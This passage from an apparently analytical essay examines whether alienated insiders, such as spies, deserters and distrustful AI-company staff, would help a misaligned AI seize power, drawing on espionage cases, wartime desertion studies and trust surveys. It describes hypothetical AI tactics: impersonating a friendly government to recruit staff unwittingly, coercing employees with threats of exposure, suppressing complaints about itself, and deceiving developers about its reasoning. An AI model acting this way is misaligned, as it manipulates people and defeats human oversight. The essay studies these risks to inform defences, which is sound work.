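Both models describe self-interested offenders better than principled ones. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", a claim that fits Tolkachev poorly. Wilder accepts that heroic spies exist but deliberately leaves them out. An intelligence agency also has an interest in believing that people betray it because something is wrong with them. If some insiders act because they sincerely think their government has lost its right to their loyalty, investigators using these models would tend to overlook them or misread their motives.

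For an AI, the most important of Wilder's three conditions is opportunity, which she thinks the internet has changed more than the other two. A disgruntled clerk in 1975 had to contact a foreign embassy, whereas an employee of an AI company may already talk to the AI all day. Hanssen wrote to his Russian handlers in 2000 that he had come close to sacrificing himself for them, "and I get silence", but an AI could always answer. Espionage rates may therefore underestimate how often staff would help a misaligned AI, because people willing to spy first had to find someone to spy for.

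Wilder suggests holding staff events to give employees more company, and setting up secure internal forums where they can criticize and dissent. She also warns that heavy surveillance breeds resentment and drives away independent, questioning people. At an AI company, those people might be the most likely to notice that a model was misbehaving. Her advice is plausible, though she gives no figures to show that forums reduce spying.

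### Secrets for a friendly government

Nathan Laatsch fits the threat model better than most of the people in PERSEREC's files. He was an IT specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, where he worked with the division responsible for catching insider threats. In March 2025, when he was 28, he emailed a foreign government to offer it classified material. According to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*, he called the Trump administration's recent actions "extremely disturbing". He said he wanted to support "the values that the United States at one time stood for".

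After the FBI received a tip, an agent posing as a representative of the foreign government began writing to Laatsch. On 1 May Laatsch left a thumb drive of secret documents in a park in Virginia. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*, he asked for citizenship in return because he did not expect things in the United States to improve in the long term. He said he was "not opposed to other compensation" but didn't need it. The FBI arrested him on 29 May, at a second handover.

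Laatsch pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026, and a judge will sentence him on 27 January 2027. Under the plea agreement, he will recommend at least 11 years in prison and prosecutors will recommend no more than 18, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*. The recipient appears in court documents only as a friendly government, but reporters have named it as Germany.

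In David Easton's terms, Laatsch had clearly lost his specific support for the people in office. His appeal to older American values suggests he still had some diffuse support for the system, although wanting another citizenship suggests he was losing that too. He may instead have acted out of self-interest. Wilder says professional intelligence officers test a source's stated motives against what he stands to gain, and Laatsch stood to gain a new life abroad. His email is still unusually good evidence of motive, because he wrote it before his arrest, when he had no reason to try to impress a judge.

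Laatsch seems to have cared more about politics and leaving the country than about money, so his case also differs from what officials expected. Good Morning America reported at the time of his arrest that current and former intelligence officials feared disarray in the agencies would lead insiders to sell secrets for profit.

He offered the documents to a government he considered friendly, not to just anyone who opposed the administration, which makes sense for someone who believed he was defending his country's values. An AI that openly asked for his help would have had to convince him that it shared those values, and he would presumably have refused one known to be misaligned. Alienated insiders may be willing to help only a few outsiders, and a misaligned AI might rarely be one of them. An allied government also has good reason to report an offer like his to Washington.

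This protection depends on the insider knowing who he is dealing with, and Laatsch didn't. He meant to help a foreign government out of conviction, but he handed the documents to the FBI. Herbig describes a similar deception by a real spy, Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for Chinese intelligence. Kuo cultivated Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, with trips and gambling money, and convinced him that the information was going to Taiwan. An AI that could pass for a friendly government or a newspaper could exploit people's principles in the same way. They would be helping the AI unwittingly, but their alienation would still have made them open to recruitment.

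### Worried staff at AI companies

Many employees of leading AI companies distrust their employers. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that many staff no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted training to stop altogether. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly.

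These employees have the access that a misaligned AI would want, but their grievance is that the companies are not careful enough with AI. Someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to release is unlikely to help it out of conviction and would probably blow the whistle on it.

Distrust of an employer has already led to more scrutiny of AI in one case. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. He and other current and former employees of AI companies then published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public.

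But the most worried employees may leave, and then the people who trust the models most would oversee them. Some of those who stay may come to trust a model more than their managers. If an employee believed that executives were hiding a dangerous test result, a model that offered to help expose it might look like an ally. Mills's sources say the most advanced models have sometimes given deceptive accounts of their reasoning, so the employee might have trouble finding out the model's real goal.

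Staff who fear that their bosses will use AI to seize power could see a model that disobeyed those bosses as the safer side. This case is harder because they might be right, but a misaligned model would also have every reason to present itself that way. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine came to believe that a chatbot was sentient. Some employees with similar beliefs may think their company mistreats its AI and distrust it as a result, which would make them more sympathetic to the model.

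Espionage rates suggest that such people would be few, though an AI might need only one with the right access. If employees helped an AI at the rate that clearance holders spy, 0.6 per million a year, a company with 5,000 employees could expect one helper every 330 years or so. At a hundred times that rate, it could expect one about every three years. The rate could be much higher than for espionage because AI companies generally vet people less strictly than intelligence agencies do, and helping a model doesn't feel like treason.

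The distrust Mills describes probably hurts a misaligned AI more than it helps, provided that worried employees have someone other than the model to tell. Reporting channels therefore matter more here than general efforts to improve morale. The 2024 letter pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections mostly cover illegal acts, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. An employee with a serious safety concern might have no lawful way to raise it outside the company, and if she did so anyway, she would be a leaker by Wilder's definition. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which protects some employees who report catastrophic risks from AI and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

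Channels like these work only for complaints that somebody can act on, from people who still expect a fair hearing. Laatsch objected to the administration itself, which no inspector general could have changed. Reporting channels might keep a disgruntled engineer from becoming alienated, but they can do much less for someone who has already decided the institution isn't worth talking to. They would also be of little use if a company let its own models sort the reports, because a misaligned model could hide complaints about itself.

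### A way back for people who have already helped

The psychiatrist David Charney interviewed Hanssen and two other convicted spies. According to Herbig, Charney concluded that money is usually the superficial motive and that the underlying one, especially in men, is an intolerable feeling of failure. Ames similarly said he wanted his first payment from the Soviets because it showed that he "was not a failure".

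In a 2014 white paper, Charney proposed a government office where spies could turn themselves in. They would avoid prison but accept other penalties and tell investigators everything they had done. Charney argues that many spies come to regret what they started but see no way to stop, because their handlers can expose them if they quit and a confession means decades in prison. Hanssen passed secrets to Moscow on and off for about 15 years, and an earlier confession would have prevented a great deal of damage.

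More lenient treatment might tempt more people to start spying, though this may be less of a problem than it sounds. Wilder notes that many captured spies had been certain they wouldn't be caught. Harold Nicholson, another CIA officer, began spying after Ames's arrest and thought he could do better. People that confident probably don't consider how long their sentence would be. But Charney's evidence comes from very few men, all of whom were caught, and no government has tried the idea on the terms he proposed.

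The proposal could suit AI companies better than intelligence agencies. An employee might do a model a small favour, such as approving access that she should have checked, and realise only later what it was for. If the model then threatened to reveal what she had done, a standing promise of lenient treatment would make the threat much weaker. Unwitting and coerced helpers might take up the offer, though a convinced helper would not want to. The company could promise leniency only in its own disciplinary decisions, since it cannot bind prosecutors.

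Speed would be a bigger problem. Hanssen's handlers needed him for years, so a confession at almost any point would have been useful. An AI might need an employee's help only once, to copy a file or change a permission, and she would have to confess within hours to make any difference. She could do that only if she already knew about the offer and believed her employer would keep its word.

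## Desertion and defection

Known spies are too rare to reveal much about how many people would turn against a government they dislike. Armies provide more evidence, because war has forced millions of soldiers to decide whether to keep serving such a government. Some desert, fewer defect to the enemy, and many others want to leave but never do.

### Why German soldiers kept fighting

By late 1944 Germany was clearly losing the war, but relatively few of its soldiers deserted. Shils and Janowitz, who had both worked in Allied psychological warfare, examined why in *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), using interrogations of German prisoners, opinion polls among them and captured documents. They concluded that Nazi convictions sustained the army "only to a very slight extent" (quoted in Library of Social Science, *Great Authors on World War II*, 2016). A soldier's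 "primary group" mattered more, meaning the handful of men he ate, slept and fought beside, who gave him company and respect. He usually went on fighting as long as the group held together and he felt he belonged to it.

Interviews with deserters supported this. Failing to fit into a group was a more important reason for deserting than political opposition, so an anti-Nazi with good friends in his company might stay.

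The historian Omer Bartov objected, in *Hitler's Army* (1991), that this could not explain the eastern front, where most German soldiers fought. Losses there were so heavy that few primary groups lasted long, yet the army held together. Bartov attributed this to years of Nazi indoctrination and to savage discipline, under which the army executed some 15,000 of its own men. The Allies' polls give him some support, since more than half of the prisoners still said they trusted Hitler at the end of 1944. Shils and Janowitz probably underrated belief and fear, but Bartov's criticism only adds to the reasons a discontented soldier might stay in the ranks.

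Records from the American Civil War provide a check that doesn't depend on what prisoners told their captors. The economists Costa and Kahn found that ideology and morale helped predict which Union soldiers shirked, but the make-up of a soldier's company mattered more. Soldiers shirked less if the others in their company were similar to them in ethnicity, occupation and age.

A poll showing widespread alienation among soldiers would poorly predict how many will leave, because comradeship can keep even alienated soldiers from leaving. But comradeship can only hold people who work closely together, so it wouldn't hold a contractor who looks after servers alone at night.

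### Obedience without loyalty

Many Soviet soldiers had good reason to hate the government they fought for. In *Fighting for Tyranny*, Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2024) studied whether Stalin's pre-war terror had made them fight less hard. They linked the war records of about 11.6 million soldiers born in Russia to files on more than two million political arrests, counting those within 10 kilometres of each soldier's birthplace.

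They expected repression to have two opposite effects. It alienates people from the state, but also convinces them that the state will punish disobedience. In their model, $\omega$ is the effort a soldier would make of his own accord, $r$ is the repression he has been exposed to, and $\bar a$ is the effort his commanders order. The strength of alienation is $\alpha$ and the strength of deterrence is $\delta$. He chooses the effort $a$ that minimises

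$$\bigl(a-(\omega-\alpha r)\bigr)^2+\delta r\,(\bar a-a)^2$$

where the second term, the expected punishment, applies only if he does less than his orders require. A soldier who falls short therefore chooses

$$a^*=\frac{\omega+r(\delta\bar a-\alpha)}{1+\delta r}$$

and one who does more than his orders require chooses $\omega-\alpha r$.

For example, suppose the ordered effort is 10, and $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 1. A reluctant soldier with an $\omega$ of 4 makes an effort of 4 if he has seen no repression, and 6.5 if $r$ is 1. The same repression lowers the effort of a keen soldier with an $\omega$ of 12 from 12 to 11. Repression therefore moves both men's effort closer to the ordered level.

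The records broadly fit this prediction. Rozenas and colleagues used two methods. One compared soldiers born in the same 25-kilometre square, because the police chose their victims fairly arbitrarily within small areas. The other used regional borders, where arrests jumped because some security chiefs were more zealous than others. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, when arrests near a soldier's birthplace rise from none to 32.

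| | Share of all soldiers | Same-square comparison | Border comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or wounded | 21.4% | +1.8 | +6.3 |
| Missing, captured, deserted, defected or punished | 25.6% | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Decorated for bravery | 17.9% | −0.7 | −3.1 |

The result for flight is the weakest of the three. It is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and it depends mainly on soldiers listed as missing, most of whom were really prisoners. The study found no consistent effect on recorded surrenders. Only 0.2 percent of soldiers are recorded as deserters, defectors or traitors. Men from heavily repressed places were slightly more likely to be among them in the first comparison, but the difference did not hold up in further checks. The study is therefore much better evidence about obedience than about defection.

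Rozenas and colleagues found little sign of another possible explanation, that commanders sent men from suspect districts to their deaths and refused them medals. These men were promoted as often as others and were no more likely to serve in the infantry. Among soldiers in the same unit at the same time, those from repressed places were still more likely to die and less likely to flee. But the difference in medals almost disappeared in this comparison, so the evidence that repression reduced initiative is weaker.

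Even the harshest state can lose this kind of obedience if people stop fearing it. In the model, if the threat of punishment disappears but the alienation remains, the reluctant soldier's effort falls from 6.5 to 3, lower than if he had never seen repression. Milder repression may not deter people at all. In *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, Zhukov (2022) studied Chechnya and conflicts across 71 countries and found that government violence increases opposition at low and moderate levels and reduces it only at extreme levels.

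Apart from fear, people who detest their own government may fight an outsider because they think the outsider is worse. Some Soviet citizens served the Germans, but hundreds of thousands of others became partisans, including many who had been alienated from Stalin's regime before the war. Slepyan, in *Why They Fought*, attributes this to political commitment, several kinds of patriotism, hatred of the invader and a desire for revenge.

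A government that ruled by fear might keep its guards and technicians at their posts during a struggle with an AI. But to detect an AI that was still hiding, it would need people to do more than their orders required, such as asking why a routine file transfer looked odd.

### From wanting to leave to leaving

*For Money or Liberty?* (Ohl, Albrecht and Koehler, 2015) cites an estimate that up to 100,000 soldiers had deserted from the Syrian army by July 2014. The researchers interviewed about 90 former members of the armed forces, nearly all Sunni Arabs. Almost 80 percent said they had not trusted their immediate superior in March 2011, when the uprising was beginning. Most of them deserted between late 2011 and early 2013, so distrust alone had not been enough to make them leave.

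Deserting took money and contacts. One conscript paid his officer 50,000 Syrian pounds to post him to Hama, where a cousin in the rebel Free Syrian Army could help him. Another bribed an officer for five days' leave and escaped with friends' help. A third told fifteen fellow soldiers, all Sunnis like himself, about his plan, and only one went with him. The rest said it was too dangerous or that they expected to be discharged soon.

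*From disaffection to desertion* (Koehler, Ohl and Albrecht 2016) argues that soldiers already had opinions about whether leaving was worth the risk, and that people they were close to persuaded them to act. This depended on what those people told them and whether the soldiers could make sense of it, not just on having close friends or relatives. *Going on the run* (Koehler 2018) adds that soldiers' moral objections to the war built up over time, but that fear for their own safety was more effective in triggering desertion.

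The political scientist Theodore McLauchlin argues in *Desertion* (2020) that trust can also keep soldiers in the ranks. According to a summary by Pearlman, he thinks combatants keep fighting if they believe their comrades share their goals and will do their part. They learn this mainly from actions that require sacrifice. Talk is less reliable because, as McLauchlin notes in the chapter *Trust, Mistrust, and Desertion in Civil Wars*, a soldier waiting for a chance to escape can fake enthusiasm.

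Armies that don't trust their soldiers can't rely on punishment to keep them. In *The Crumbling of Armies in Contemporary Syria*, McLauchlin describes the effects of punishment there as ambiguous. Threats frighten some soldiers into staying, but if commanders suspect everyone from a particular group, its loyal members also have a reason to desert. An AI company that treated every employee with a complaint as a security risk could make the same mistake.

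Not everyone who left the Syrian army changed sides. Roughly half of the people Ohl and colleagues interviewed left the country instead of fighting the regime. Some of the others joined the rebels partly because they needed food or pay. One officer said the Free Syrian Army paid recruits $50 a month, which was useful to men who had just given up their income.

A soldier serves the enemy in this way only if he wants to leave, manages to do so and then joins the other side. If $w$ is the share of soldiers who want to leave, $e$ the share of those who get away, and $s$ the share of those who then join the enemy, the proportion who defect is

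$$d = w\,e\,s$$

Suppose 40 percent of an army want to leave, a tenth of them manage it, and half of those join the enemy. Then 2 percent of the army defects. If discontent doubled to 80 percent, the figure would rise to 4 percent. If discontent stayed at 40 percent but everyone who wanted to leave could do so, it would rise to 20 percent. A morale survey measures only $w$, the share who want to leave, so it would not detect the second change.

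People can also help the other side without leaving. A Syrian rebel claimed that his side got about 40 percent of its weapons and ammunition through deals with the regime, whose officers sold them "not because they love the revolution, but because they love money". An employee who helped an AI could also stay in her job, and would not need a smuggler or a cousin across the front line to help her escape. Estimates based on desertion could therefore understate how many people would help an AI, because the difficulty of escaping stops some people from deserting.

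### An open invitation in Vietnam

Governments have sometimes tried to make changing sides easier. In 1963 South Vietnam, on American and British advice, began a programme called Chieu Hoi, or "Open Arms", for members of the communist Viet Cong. According to Koch's history for the RAND Corporation, *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971* (1973), people who accepted the offer, called "ralliers", received a political pardon, 45 to 60 days at a reception centre, political lectures, optional job training and a six-month deferment of military service. In 1967 the government also promised ralliers careers that matched their experience, hoping to attract senior people.

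More than 194,000 people had rallied by the end of 1971. Koch's summary puts the cost of processing, retraining and resettling one person at $14 in 1963 and $250 in 1967, but the main text gives more than $350 for 1967. Dividing the programme's total cost by the number of ralliers gives higher figures for some years, partly because the money also paid for armed propaganda teams.

| | Ralliers | Programme cost | Cost per rallier |
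|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 27,178 | $9.9 million | about $360 |
| 1968 | 18,171 | $22.9 million | about $1,260 |
| 1969 | 47,023 | $28.5 million | about $610 |
| 1970 | 32,565 | $12.9 million | about $400 |

Few ralliers seem to have had a political conversion. Koch calls their motives "hardly ideological", drawing on *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale* (Carrier and Thomson, 1966), which used interviews and the personnel cards of over a thousand ralliers. People left because they were hungry, ill, homesick, afraid of dying, or tired of their political officers watching them. Many still approved of some of the Viet Cong's aims and expected it to win.

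Others had never been loyal. In one set of interviews with defectors, those the Viet Cong had forced to join had served a median of seven and a half months before leaving, compared with 36 months for volunteers.

The state of the government they were joining mattered too. In May 1963, people were rallying at a rate of about 1,700 a month. By November, when a coup overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem, the rate was below 100. It dropped again in early 1968, during the communists' Tet Offensive. The number of ralliers peaked in 1969, after the offensive had failed and the government had taken control of more of the countryside. This gave people more confidence in the government's future and made it easier to reach. North Vietnamese soldiers accounted for only 1,108 of the roughly 145,000 ralliers from 1967 to 1971, perhaps because changing sides would have cut them off from their families in the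 north.

The totals are probably too high. American advisers thought only 8,000 to 10,000 of the first 16,000 ralliers were genuine. A later scheme paid third parties to bring people in, which encouraged fraud, and officials reclassified some of the 1969 ralliers as refugees or forced labourers. The Viet Cong could also press a man back into service after he had gone home, and he could then rally again. For most of the period, the authorities had no effective way to track people after they left the centres.

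The number who then actively served the government is also uncertain. The armed propaganda teams, which sent former Viet Cong into contested villages to win people over, had about 5,400 members in 1970, or about 3 percent of everyone who had rallied by then. Another 1,517 ralliers were scouts for American units at the end of 1968. Many more joined South Vietnam's regular and local forces, so the true share was higher. Some ralliers were reliable. There is no record of any going over to the Viet Cong during the Tet Offensive, and many fought to defend the reception centres.

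The programme attracted few senior people. The Simulmatics Corporation argued in a 1966 study, which Koch quotes, that a Viet Cong leader would need a political reason as well as hardship to change sides. Ralliers rarely got the careers they were promised, because many officials did not want to reward former enemies. By the end of 1971, no rallier had taken the examination that would have let former Viet Cong officers join the South Vietnamese army at an equivalent rank.

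If this pattern holds for AI, alienation may matter most among the people with the most valuable access. A junior employee might help because of debts or fear, whereas someone with a good career would need to believe that changing sides was right. But an AI might struggle to make people trust its promises. In November 1964 about 4,000 Viet Cong surrendered in one province, where nobody had prepared food or housing for them. Most left within a week, when they realised that the government would not keep its promises.

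### A defector who stayed at his desk

Adolf Tolkachev, the Soviet radar engineer who spied for the CIA, had political reasons for spying before anyone promised him anything. On New Year's Day 1979 he told his CIA handler, "I am a dissident at heart" (Murphy 2015, *America's Soviet Sweetheart*). He had earlier thought of sending out protest leaflets but decided they would achieve nothing.

Tolkachev's main difficulty was getting the CIA to accept his help. According to a description of David Hoffman's book *The Billion Dollar Spy* on Bookrastinating (2015), the agency rebuffed him four times. Its Moscow chief suspected a trap by the KGB, the Soviet security service. For more than a year, Tolkachev was willing to help but of almost no use to the United States.

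*Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) draws on the CIA's operational files. Tolkachev kept approaching the Americans at great personal risk before they had agreed to pay him anything, which is fairly strong evidence that his stated convictions were sincere. However, he also asked for money, and intelligence agencies like to think that their best agents act from conviction. Edward Lee Howard, a trainee whom the CIA had dismissed, later betrayed Tolkachev, and the Soviet authorities executed Tolkachev in 1986.

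Tolkachev was useful to the CIA because he stayed in his job. If he had merely lost faith in the Soviet system and resigned, the CIA would have gained nothing. An AI that received an offer like his would have to consider, as the CIA did, that the volunteer might be a security officer testing it.

### When desertion would be enough

While a misaligned AI was still hiding, it would mainly need a few people to work for it from inside their institutions, as Tolkachev did for the CIA. An engineer who resigned in disgust would lose the access that made her useful to the AI, and might warn others. Widespread withdrawal could still help the AI a little, for example if so many people left a monitoring team that nobody had time to read the alerts.

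Withdrawal would help the AI much more if the conflict came into the open. A government trying to shut the AI down would need technicians to disconnect servers, police to secure buildings and perhaps soldiers to fight. The AI would benefit from each one who stayed at home, even if none of them wanted it to win. For years, desertion weakened the Syrian army without destroying it. Then, in late 2024, government soldiers abandoned their posts as rebels advanced from the north-west to Damascus in less than two weeks, and the regime fell.

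Low legitimacy would probably be most dangerous at this stage, because far more people are willing to abandon a failing government than to work for its enemy. Fear could keep them at their posts for a while, but they might all leave at once if the government seemed about to lose.

If the AI won before machines could replace human workers, it would need people's obedience more than their loyalty. But the Red Army records suggest that frightened people may do what they are told and little more. Such workers could keep a power station running but would have little reason to report a fault the AI had missed.

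## Surveys of trust in governments and in AI

Unlike army records, surveys can reach people whom no war has forced to choose a side, and they show that distrust of government is very common. In late 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed people in 33 of its member countries and in five countries that hope to join. Respondents rated their trust in their national government from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). According to *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), 43 percent of people in the average member country chose 4 or lower, and 40 percent chose 6 or higher.

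The average has hardly changed since 2023, but countries differ widely. The United States did not take part, but the Partnership for Public Service, an American non-profit, asked Americans the same question in spring 2026. Its *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* (2026) reports that 27 percent trusted the federal government, compared with 62 percent in Switzerland, 57 percent in Norway and 26 percent in Chile. In Greece the figure fell from 32 percent in 2023 to 24 percent in 2025, according to the news site ot.gr (2026).

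The Pew Research Center uses a stricter measure. It asks how often Americans trust the government in Washington to do what is right, and counts only those who answer "just about always" or "most of the time". *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) puts the share at 17 percent in September 2025, compared with 73 percent in 1958, when pollsters first asked. Someone who trusts Washington some of the time might choose 6 on the OECD's scale but would not count for Pew, so the wording probably explains part of the gap between Pew's 17 percent and the OECD's 27 percent.

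### What distrust measures

The 43 percent with low or no trust is not a reliable measure of the alienated share of the population, because trust shifts with the party in the White House. In May 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 35 percent of Democrats and 11 percent of Republicans trusted the federal government by Pew's measure. By September 2025, under Donald Trump, the figures were 9 and 26 percent. It is unlikely that about a quarter of Democrats became alienated in 16 months while many Republicans recovered from alienation. More likely, most of these people disliked whoever was president, which in David Easton's terms is a loss of specific support.

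Trust can also rise quickly when a country is attacked. CBS and the *New York Times* found that 31 percent of Americans trusted the government in January 2001 and 55 percent in late October, after the September 11 attacks. By the following July, trust had fallen to 38 percent. Ukrainians' trust in their president rose even more after the Russian invasion. Earlier polls may therefore be a poor guide to how people would react if an AI openly attacked their country, but an AI that stayed hidden would not cause such a rise in trust.

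In Greece, trust in government fell sharply without the state losing its citizens' basic cooperation. More than half of Greeks tended to trust their government in 2004. By 2012, during a depression that destroyed a quarter of the economy, only 7 percent did. The OECD notes that trust has stayed lower and less stable since then, even though the economy has recovered. Greeks expressed much of their anger by voting, abandoning one of the two parties that had governed for decades, and the state continued to function.

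The OECD also asks a question closer to alienation, which is whether the political system allows "people like you" to have a say in what the government does. *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that only 31 percent think it does, although 68 percent think voting influences the government. Trust in government is 47 percentage points higher among people who feel they have a say than among those who don't. But someone whose party has just lost an election may also feel she has no say, and change her mind when it wins. The question also doesn't measure whether people think they owe their institutions any loyalty, which is the part of alienation that matters most for the threat model.

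People trust the police, courts and armed forces more than they trust national governments. A warehouse manager who gets a suspicious order would call the police, so the police could receive plenty of warnings from the public even when the government is very unpopular.

### Trusting a chatbot

The most striking figures on trust in AI come from the Global Dialogues, a series of surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that promotes public involvement in decisions about AI. In 2025 it held seven rounds, most with about 1,000 people, across 70 countries. The figures below come from two of the project's publications. *How the World Lives with AI* is an index for the whole year, and *People are relying on AI for emotional support* combines the March, May and August rounds.

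| | Share who agree | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives | 58% | 2025 index |
| Trust AI chatbots | 55% | 2025 index |
| Trust their chatbot to act in their best interest | 50% | March, May and August |
| Trust AI to make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives | 38% | March, May and August |
| Trust AI companies | about 34% | 2025 index |

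The 58 and 50 percent figures measure different things. The 50 percent figure is the share of people who trust their chatbot, whatever they think of politicians. The 58 percent figure is the share who trust chatbots more than politicians, which is a low standard. A man who rates his chatbot three out of five and his member of parliament one out of five belongs to the 58 percent, though he is hardly enthusiastic about AI. If the two index figures cover the same people, at least 3 percent of them trust chatbots more than politicians without trusting chatbots.

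The 50 and 55 percent figures probably measure much the same thing. The lower one comes from 3,076 people in three rounds, while the index covers the whole year, so trust may have risen in later rounds. A small change in wording could also have raised the figure.

The question about decisions is the most relevant to the threat model, and only a minority favours AI on it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* nevertheless says that "the global public" consistently reports that AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives. The share who agreed rose slightly in each round, but 38 percent is well short of a majority. Many people seem to trust chatbots more than politicians without wanting chatbots to replace them.

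Even 38 percent may be too high for the world as a whole. The participants answered through an AI-enabled interface, which people who dislike AI would be more likely to avoid. Two-thirds of them used AI for emotional support at least once a month, so they were probably keener on it than other people in their countries. A round of 1,000 people in 70 countries also includes only about 14 from each, too few to describe any one country.

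### From trust to action

Trust doesn't imply allegiance. In the same surveys, people trusted their family doctors more than chatbots, but even a patient who is sure her doctor has her interests at heart and takes whatever he prescribes wouldn't help him take control of the hospital by force.

Someone who trusts a chatbot would have to change her mind about several more things before she helped a misaligned AI out of conviction. She would have to think that AI should govern as well as advise, that this particular system should do so, and that it may take power without anyone's permission. She would also have to be willing to risk her job or her freedom to help it. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that general attitudes predict specific acts poorly. Attitudes predict behaviour much better when people are asked about the act itself, and the Global Dialogues figures don't come from a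 question about helping an AI gain power.

Survey answers also depend on what respondents have in mind. People who say they trust their chatbot are presumably thinking of a legal product that helps them with tax forms and personal troubles. They might feel differently about the same system if they learned it had deceived its developers. Some users do become attached to one particular model, and that attachment may be a better sign of loyalty than trust in chatbots generally.

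Trust matters more for unwitting helpers, who don't need to change their minds about anything. A purchasing clerk who relies on an AI assistant may approve an unusual order because the assistant recommended it.

Low trust in AI companies could also be a problem. If a company announced that its model was misaligned, and the model told users that the company was lying, some would trust the model more than the company. However, a company would have little to gain from inventing such an embarrassing story, so users might doubt the model's claim unless it could persuade them otherwise.

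### Accepting AI in government

International comparisons give little support for the idea that failing institutions make people turn to AI. If they did, people should be keenest on AI in the countries where they trust their governments least. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), finds that only 31 percent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Americans are also less excited about AI than people in most other countries. In Singapore, 81 percent trust their government to regulate it, as do 76 percent in Indonesia, and people in both countries are among the most optimistic about the technology.

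Comparing individuals within a country is more informative than comparing countries, which differ in many other ways. The OECD asked people whether they expected their government's use of AI to meet six standards, such as lowering costs, treating people fairly and leaving important decisions to humans. On average, 35 percent did not expect it to meet any of them. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that people who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but that high-trust countries were not consistently more optimistic. The governments of Norway and Iceland are among the most trusted in the survey, yet more than 40 percent of people in each country had little confidence in their government's use of AI.

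Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, found a similar link between trust and acceptance in Britain and Japan. They analysed responses from 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan to online surveys from November 2024. On a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (complete), participants rated their support for AI helping members of parliament make better decisions, and for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, used the same surveys to study administrative work, so the two articles do not independently confirm each other.

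The table shows the average support for each use and the estimated gap in support between people with the most and the least trust in government, after controlling for age, sex, education, ideology, willingness to take risks and trust in other people. The gap is the published coefficient multiplied by six, because the articles measure trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What AI would do | Average, UK | Trust gap, UK | Average, Japan | Trust gap, Japan |
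|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine administrative tasks | 2.72 | +0.8 | 3.08 | +0.5 |
| Complex administrative tasks | 2.23 | +0.6 | 2.75 | +0.5 |
| Help members of parliament decide | 2.12 | +0.6 | 2.48 | +0.5 |
| Decide instead of politicians | 1.40 | +0.1 | 2.21 | +0.3 |

All the gaps count against the threat model, since the people who trusted their government most were the most willing to accept AI. The British gap for replacing politicians with AI is too small to distinguish from zero, though. Nearly four in five Britons gave that idea the lowest possible rating, which left little room for trust to make a difference.

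General opinions of AI mattered more than trust. When Pickering and colleagues controlled for those opinions, the British trust gap for helping members of parliament fell from 0.6 to 0.3. The gap between those who most and least agreed that AI has many beneficial uses was about 1.4. A reputation for being useful would probably do more than a collapse of trust in government to get Britons to accept a bigger role for an AI in politics.

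### When people want the politicians replaced

The German evidence is closer to the threat model but still gives it little support. *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (König, 2022) surveyed 1,115 people about three uses of AI: doing administrative work, assisting political decisions and replacing politicians. Political discontent made no clear difference to support for the first two. People less satisfied with democracy were slightly more willing to see AI replace politicians. Only about 10 percent of participants scored at or above the midpoint of the scale measuring support for replacing politicians.

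In König's study, people with populist views were less supportive of replacing politicians with AI. The study defines populism as the belief that politics should carry out the single true will of the people as directly as possible. The result suggests that some populists want ordinary people to rule, which replacing politicians with AI wouldn't achieve. It doesn't show that people who hate the elite also reject AI, because König deliberately measured populism separately from anger at politicians, which many other populism scales include.

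König also shows how easily a question can exaggerate support. In surveys by IE University in Spain, about half of Europeans said they would replace some members of parliament with AI. But the question also proposed cutting the number of members, so anyone who wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes.

Two other studies find that distrust of leaders makes people more open to AI. *Why Real Citizens Would Turn to Artificial Leaders* (2021), by the psychologists Nicolas Spatola and Karl MacDorman, reports two experiments and a follow-up study. People accepted artificial decision-makers in politics and security more readily when they considered their leaders untrustworthy, disappointing or immoral. Anxiety about the state of the world also made artificial leaders seem a more reliable substitute for human ones.

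In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) tested a more specific kind of distrust among about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024. They asked whether AI should set interest rates instead of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Trump had appointed its chair, Jerome Powell, and Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that a president from their own party had appointed Powell and others that a president from the opposing party had. Support for AI was higher among participants who were told that the opposing party's president had appointed him.

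Some participants would have ignored this information or already had a firm opinion of Powell. The study therefore also estimates the effect on "compliers", meaning those whose view of Powell's political side changed because of what they read:

$$\text{effect on compliers} = \frac{\text{difference in support for AI between the two groups}}{\text{difference in the share who see Powell as from the other party}}$$

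For these people, support rose by more than 45 percent. The average effect on everyone who read the message must be smaller. If, hypothetically, the message changed how 30 percent of participants viewed Powell and raised overall support for AI by 3 percentage points, the effect on those whose view changed would be 10 points.

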